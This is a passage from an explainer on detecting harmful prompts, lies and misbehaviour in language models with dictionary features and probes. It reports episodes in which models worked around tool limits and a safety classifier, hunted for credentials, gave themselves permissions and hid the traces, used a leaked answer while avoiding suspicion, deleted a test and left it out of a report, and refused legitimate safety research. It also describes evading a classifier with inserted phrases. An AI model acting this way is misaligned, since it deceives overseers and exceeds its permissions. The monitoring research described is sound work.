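The 0.96 came from a dictionary trained on data that was 90 percent biology. Adding biology data improved the feature classifiers on every set except the human one. A dictionary tends to cover a concept better when it appears more often in the training data, so more biology data should produce more and finer biology features. But the added text was synthetic, like most of the test prompts, so part of the gain may come from that resemblance, which would also explain why the human set showed no improvement.

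Bricken and colleagues also trained a classifier on the dictionary's error alone, and it did about as well as the one trained on features. They suspected that shrinkage leaves a small remnant of every feature in the error. Whatever the cause, a classifier's success on features doesn't show that the dictionary has isolated the concept of a dangerous request, because the same information can be available outside the features.

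### A flaw that the features exposed

Because features have labels, the researchers could check what their classifier relied on, and they found that it had learned a coincidence in its training data. One feature with a large weight towards "harmless" responded to instructions about formatting academic work. It was active on 10 to 15 percent of the prompts in three synthetic sets, mostly harmless ones.

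To see how much this mattered, the researchers took 300 harmful prompts and made 900 altered versions by adding phrases chosen to activate the feature. Both kinds of classifier had rated the originals as very likely harmful, but they rated almost all the altered versions as harmless. The raw-activation classifier had therefore learned the same coincidence, but the researchers could not have seen this by reading its weights. They also looked for a similar weakness using the largest weights on raw activations, but the phrases they found were far less effective.

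They concluded that raw activations are a strong baseline and may be preferable when accuracy matters more than being able to inspect the classifier. They asked readers to treat the work as preliminary.

### Probes on raw activations

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, published a less favourable result. They wanted to detect harmful intent in users' prompts to the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model, including prompts that used jailbreaks. They trained classifiers on 4,046 examples and kept 3,850 others for a harder test, which used collections of prompts and jailbreaks that the classifiers had not seen. The test also included requests that looked harmful but weren't, such as an instruction to repeat an alarming sentence in capital letters.

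They had expected features to do better on the harder test. A classifier limited to a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to learn coincidences than one that can use every number in the activation. The opposite happened:

| Classifier | Familiar kinds of prompt | Unfamiliar kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on raw activations | Perfect | Almost perfect (0.999) |
| Best single feature | Could not fit even the training prompts | Worse than the probe |
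| About 20 features | Almost perfect | Clearly worse than the probe |

The single-feature result shows that, for harmful intent at least, no single feature in the dictionary was enough to serve as an alarm. The researchers used labelled prompts to pick the feature, so a feature picked only by its own label could hardly have separated the training prompts better.

Training the dictionary further on conversations closed about half of the gap between the features and the probe, so its original training data was part of the problem. This suggests that Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries, which were trained without any conversations, may also have been poorly suited to this kind of task. The dictionary also lost relevant information. On familiar prompts, a probe trained on the dictionary's reconstruction of the activations scored only 0.0018 below one trained on the original activations, but on unfamiliar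 prompts it scored 0.048 below. Further training on conversations reduced the 0.048 gap only to 0.039.

Smith and colleagues considered several explanations. The dictionary may lack important directions, or it may represent misleading cues as clearly as relevant ones. Another possibility is that harmful intent isn't a simple combination of a few concepts, since it depends partly on the values of whoever labels the prompts. In that case, even a perfect dictionary might perform worse than a probe, and the experiment would show a limit of classifying prompts by a few readable concepts, regardless of how those concepts were found. The probe would still be the better choice for monitoring.

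Like Anthropic's researchers, the team found features useful for checking data. A feature for question marks separated the two classes well because only the harmless training prompts contained questions. The team removed such differences before running the comparison, which probably helped the raw probe too. The comparison therefore understates how useful the features were. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found similar flaws in data with simple methods that need no dictionary. Across many datasets, they also found that features gave no consistent improvement over ordinary probes.

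The Anthropic and Google DeepMind results don't necessarily conflict. Anthropic's dictionary was trained on large amounts of text about the subject it had to recognise, and it did best on the test that changed the language or encoding of the prompts but kept their content. Google DeepMind changed the content and the jailbreaks. Features may work better on a familiar request in a new form than on a new kind of request.

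*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found that classifiers using features outperformed those using raw activations when little computation was available at inference time. When more is available, the paper recommends asking the model a question about the text and training a probe on the activations that follow.

A monitor has to run on every conversation, so the amount of computation it needs matters. According to Anthropic, using Claude 3.5 Haiku as a separate safety filter for Claude 3.5 Sonnet raises the cost of running the model by about 25 percent. In 2025, the company found that a monitor could reuse the main model's own computations at a much lower cost and with little loss of accuracy. Probes and features both have this advantage over a separate filter, but a feature monitor also needs a dictionary.

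### Detecting lies

Lies are a more direct test than harmful prompts, because the model itself produces a lie, while a harmful prompt shows what the user wants and the model may well refuse it. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared lie detectors trained on either raw activations or features from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. Across several kinds of lie, features mostly did as well as raw activations or slightly worse. The main exception was a setting the paper calls harm pressure, in which signals related to safety overlap with signs of deception. There, features improved some detectors' scores. Smith and colleagues cite an experiment by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research in which probes on raw activations detected deceptive behaviour better than probes on features.

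These experiments show that much of the information about lying remains after a dictionary splits the activations into features, but not that a feature labelled "deception" activates when a model lies. A detector trained on examples of lies can combine any features that help, including some whose labels have nothing to do with honesty, so it could score just as well if the deception feature never activated.

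A feature could also pass a simple test because it responds to particular words rather than to the behavior being tested. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, examined features that are more active on text containing step-by-step reasoning. They inserted a few words typical of such text into passages without any reasoning. This activated between 45 and 90 percent of the features, depending on the model, layer and dataset. Features chosen by comparing honest with dishonest answers could have the same weakness if the dishonest answers tend to use certain phrases. Inserting those phrases into honest answers would test for this.

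Anthropic had already shown that linear probes can detect deceptive behaviour without a dictionary of features. In its work on sleeper agents, it trained probes on small, generic datasets that contained no information about the models' hidden behaviour, and used them to flag prompts that would trigger it. However, researchers had deliberately trained these models to misbehave, and a model that becomes deceptive by accident may represent its deception differently.

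### Monitoring newer Claude models

By 2026, Anthropic was using dictionary features to investigate its models before release. It reported the results in system cards, which accompany new models and describe their abilities and safety tests. It published the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 in February and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model available only to selected partners, in April.

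For each model, Anthropic trained a new dictionary on activations from about two thirds of the way through the layers. The activations came from a version of the model partway through post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic also checked that the dictionary's error and sparsity stayed stable on other versions of the model.

An automated system wrote pairs of texts with and without a given concept, such as deception, unsafe behaviour or awareness of being tested, and used them to find matching features. Anthropic then tracked these features on samples of the model's work during training. For Mythos Preview, it flagged a transcript if a feature's highest activation was in the top 1 percent of a reference set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and removed uninteresting ones, such as those where the model was only reading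 or writing fiction about a concept. People then reviewed the most worrying groups.

This filtering is necessary because a threshold at the top 1 percent flags about one ordinary transcript in 100 for every feature. Suppose one transcript in 10,000 contains serious misbehaviour, and a feature catches every case. The share of its flags that are real is then

$$\frac{0.0001}{0.0001 + 0.9999 \times 0.01} \approx 0.01,$$

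or about one in 100. Monitoring more features would add more false alarms. The card doesn't report how many transcripts the system flagged or how many proved to be real problems, so readers can't work out the actual rate.

### Episodes in Claude Mythos Preview

The card describes several episodes in detail, all from earlier versions of the model. Anthropic believes the most aggressive behaviour is much rarer and milder in the final version.

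| What the model did | Labels of features active at the time |
|---|---|
| Searched for files about how its task would be graded | Strategic manipulation |
| Worked around a limit on its tools | Snooping and stealthy investigation; security bypass |
| Emptied files that it had no tool to delete | Guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing |
| Hunted for login credentials it had not been given | Security risks and data leaks; unsafe and risky code |
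| Tried to get around a safety classifier's decision | Evasion; secrecy; policy violation |
| Gave itself extra permissions and removed the traces | Backdoors; malware; concealed or deceptive actions |
| Used an answer it was not supposed to see, then hid this | Cheating; avoiding suspicion; strategic manipulation |

The last episode is the most informative because it shows feature activity before and after the model saw the answer to its task. The model had been told not to read certain records, but an overly broad search returned the answer. No worrying features were active when the model wrote the search, which suggests an accident. After the answer appeared, features for cheating and for having privileged information activated strongly. The model then submitted the leaked figure and widened the margin of error to make the result look less suspicious. Features for avoiding suspicion were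 active during this step. If these features responded only to the general subject of the task, they would have been active from the start.

In this case the model also wrote down what it was doing, reasoning that the margin should be "tight but not implausibly tight". Someone reading the transcript could have noticed the problem without looking at the features, and the features may have been responding partly to the model's own words. The attempt to get around the classifier is better evidence that features can reveal something the text doesn't, because secrecy and evasion features were active while the model wrote a comment that mentioned neither.

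Even there, the features did not establish what the model was trying to do. Anthropic compared them with descriptions from an "activation verbaliser", a version of the model trained to describe activations in ordinary language. These descriptions suggested that the model regarded its plan as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features reflected that the model was circumventing a check, but did not show that the model represented this as wrong. The classifier also blocked the second attempt, and the model then wrote an acceptable program.

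In the file-emptying episode, a bug in the training task had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead, which was a valid solution. The label "guilt and shame" on one feature makes the episode sound like a confession, though the request had only implied that the model should not do this. Anthropic's main concern was that rewarding a model in training for doing something it represents as wrong might make other misbehaviour more likely.

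### Deception features without an intention to deceive

Two cases in the Opus 4.6 card show why an active deception feature doesn't prove that the model is deceiving anyone. In one, a tool returned 492 as the answer to a mathematics problem instead of the correct answer, 491. The model told the user that the tool had returned 491. The researchers suspected a deliberate lie because features for deception and errors were active.

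Anthropic then traced how other features contributed to the answer. The model had already worked out 491 while reading the question, and this result outweighed the number from the tool. The misreport was therefore probably a mistake in combining two sources of information. But features for deception and false information became active after the model wrote 491. The verbaliser (earlier called an activation oracle) also described the answer as deceptive. Anthropic concluded that the model did not set out to deceive but recognised afterwards that its statement was misleading.

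A monitor based on these features would have correctly flagged a false statement, but only after the model had made it, and would have given the wrong impression of its cause. The card also describes what happened next in too few cases to show whether the model usually corrects itself once the features activate.

In the other case, Opus 4.6 refused a legitimate AI safety research request to make test prompts look more realistic. Features for harmful requests and deception activated on the user's message, before the model began to answer, and Anthropic took them as a sign of how the model interpreted the request. This supported the view that the refusal was an honest misjudgement. The researchers also found that no new features for concealment or false excuses activated while the model explained itself, but this is weaker evidence because nobody has measured how reliably such features activate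 when a model invents an excuse.

The same card gives partial figures on how often some features activate. One group of features related to being tested activated for relevant reasons on about one in 1,000 training transcripts, and the model usually also mentioned its suspicion in the text. A feature for panic and anxiety activated for relevant reasons on about 0.5 percent of training episodes. It activated when the model kept switching between two answers in apparent distress, but also during many long stretches of reasoning with no sign of distress. These figures exclude irrelevant activations, so they are not false-alarm rates.

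Anthropic also looked for features that became more or less active as training progressed. In Opus 4.6, features for fictional AI systems became less active on tests of misbehaviour, and those for uncertainty and factual accuracy became more active on tests of honesty. The researchers found no particularly worrying pattern. The same analysis of the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5 had found a large increase in representations of being tested, so the method can sometimes detect important changes.

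### Changing the features

Anthropic also tested whether changing a feature's strength alters the misbehaviour, using the episode in which Mythos Preview hunted for credentials. The researchers cut the transcript off at an earlier point, steered the model with the "unsafe and risky code" feature at various strengths, and had it continue from there many times.

Turning the feature down reduced the behaviour, as its label would suggest. The model continued the task by ordinary means without considering the risky action. But turning the feature up also reduced the behaviour, because the model described the task as unsafe and refused to continue. These refusals appeared at steering strengths well below those that garbled the output. In some other settings, misbehaviour became more common with moderate steering, then less common again with stronger steering.

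Anthropic suggests that such features represent both a forbidden action and disapproval of it. A small increase might bring the action to mind, while a large one might trigger a refusal. The ten emotion directions closest to the feature all represented intense negative emotions, such as hatred and disgust, which fits this explanation. However, the overlap was small, with a cosine similarity of only 0.13 for the closest direction.

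This result contrasts with one from Claude 3 Sonnet, which wrote a less secure program when the team clamped the unsafe-code feature to 5 times its maximum. The two experiments used different models, dictionaries and tasks, so we can't tell which difference was responsible. The effects of individual Mythos Preview features also often changed during post-training, so a result from one version might not apply to the next.

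Neither card shows that dictionary features for being tested affect behaviour. Anthropic found that suppressing representations of testing led to more misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful requests, but it used directions calculated from contrasting prompts instead of features. The clearest results on destructive actions in Mythos Preview also came from directions, which represented emotions and personality traits. Steering towards calm made destructive actions more common, while steering towards frustration or caution made them rarer, apparently because the model thought for longer before acting.

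### Missed cases and agreement between methods

In one episode, Mythos Preview was told to make failing tests pass without modifying any test files. It deleted one that its changes had broken and did not mention this in its report. A feature for knowingly breaking rules was active during the deletion. For about 10 percent of the tokens, the verbaliser also produced descriptions of a worry about being graded, although the model never mentioned grading in the transcript. The researchers found no feature for this worry, so a monitor that relied only on features would have missed it. They suspected that the dictionary was too small to have learned such a feature.

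But the verbaliser could also have been wrong. Anthropic warns that it may invent details, and treats a concept as well supported only when it appears repeatedly. The prompt mentioned a reward, so the verbaliser's mention of grading may have come from there, without grading affecting the model's decisions. The researchers did not test whether the supposed worry affected the deletion.

Agreement between features and the verbaliser makes an interpretation more credible, but the two methods are not fully independent. Both read the same model's activations, and the verbaliser is itself a version of that model, so both could show a concept that is present only because the text mentions it. Methods can also disagree. For awareness of being tested, a probe made from contrasting prompts was noisy and correlated only weakly with the verbaliser's descriptions. The steering experiments provide more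 independent evidence, as do the replies sampled after a user asked Opus 4.6 whether it was sure about 491.

The choice of episodes is a larger limitation. The researchers found some transcripts because a feature had activated, so they can't tell from these how often misbehaviour occurs without that feature activating. In other cases they noticed bad behaviour first and then looked for relevant features, which carries the same risk of a chance match as in the case of the forgotten word.

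A fairer test would have people label a random sample of transcripts without seeing any feature activations. Researchers would choose the features and thresholds beforehand, then count how many bad and harmless transcripts the features flag. Because serious misbehaviour is rare, they would need a very large sample or extra examples from tests designed to provoke it. Including similar transcripts in which the model behaved well would show whether a feature tracks misbehaviour or just a risky subject.

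### From features to scored transcripts

Later cards measured some of these internal signs. In the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, an automated investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of behavioural tests, and a judge model scored them from 1 to 10. A score of 6 for awareness of being tested means that the internal evidence connects this awareness to a specific choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 percent of the transcripts scored 6 or higher, compared with 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

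These scores cover far more transcripts than a handful of case studies, but they do not measure how often dictionary features activate, and the connection to a choice is a judge model's interpretation. cheema objects that the card gives little indication of the direction or size of the awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. A model that suspects a test might refuse a harmful request it would otherwise accept, or it might refuse either way. To find out, researchers would have to suppress the awareness and run the same tests again, as Anthropic did for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.
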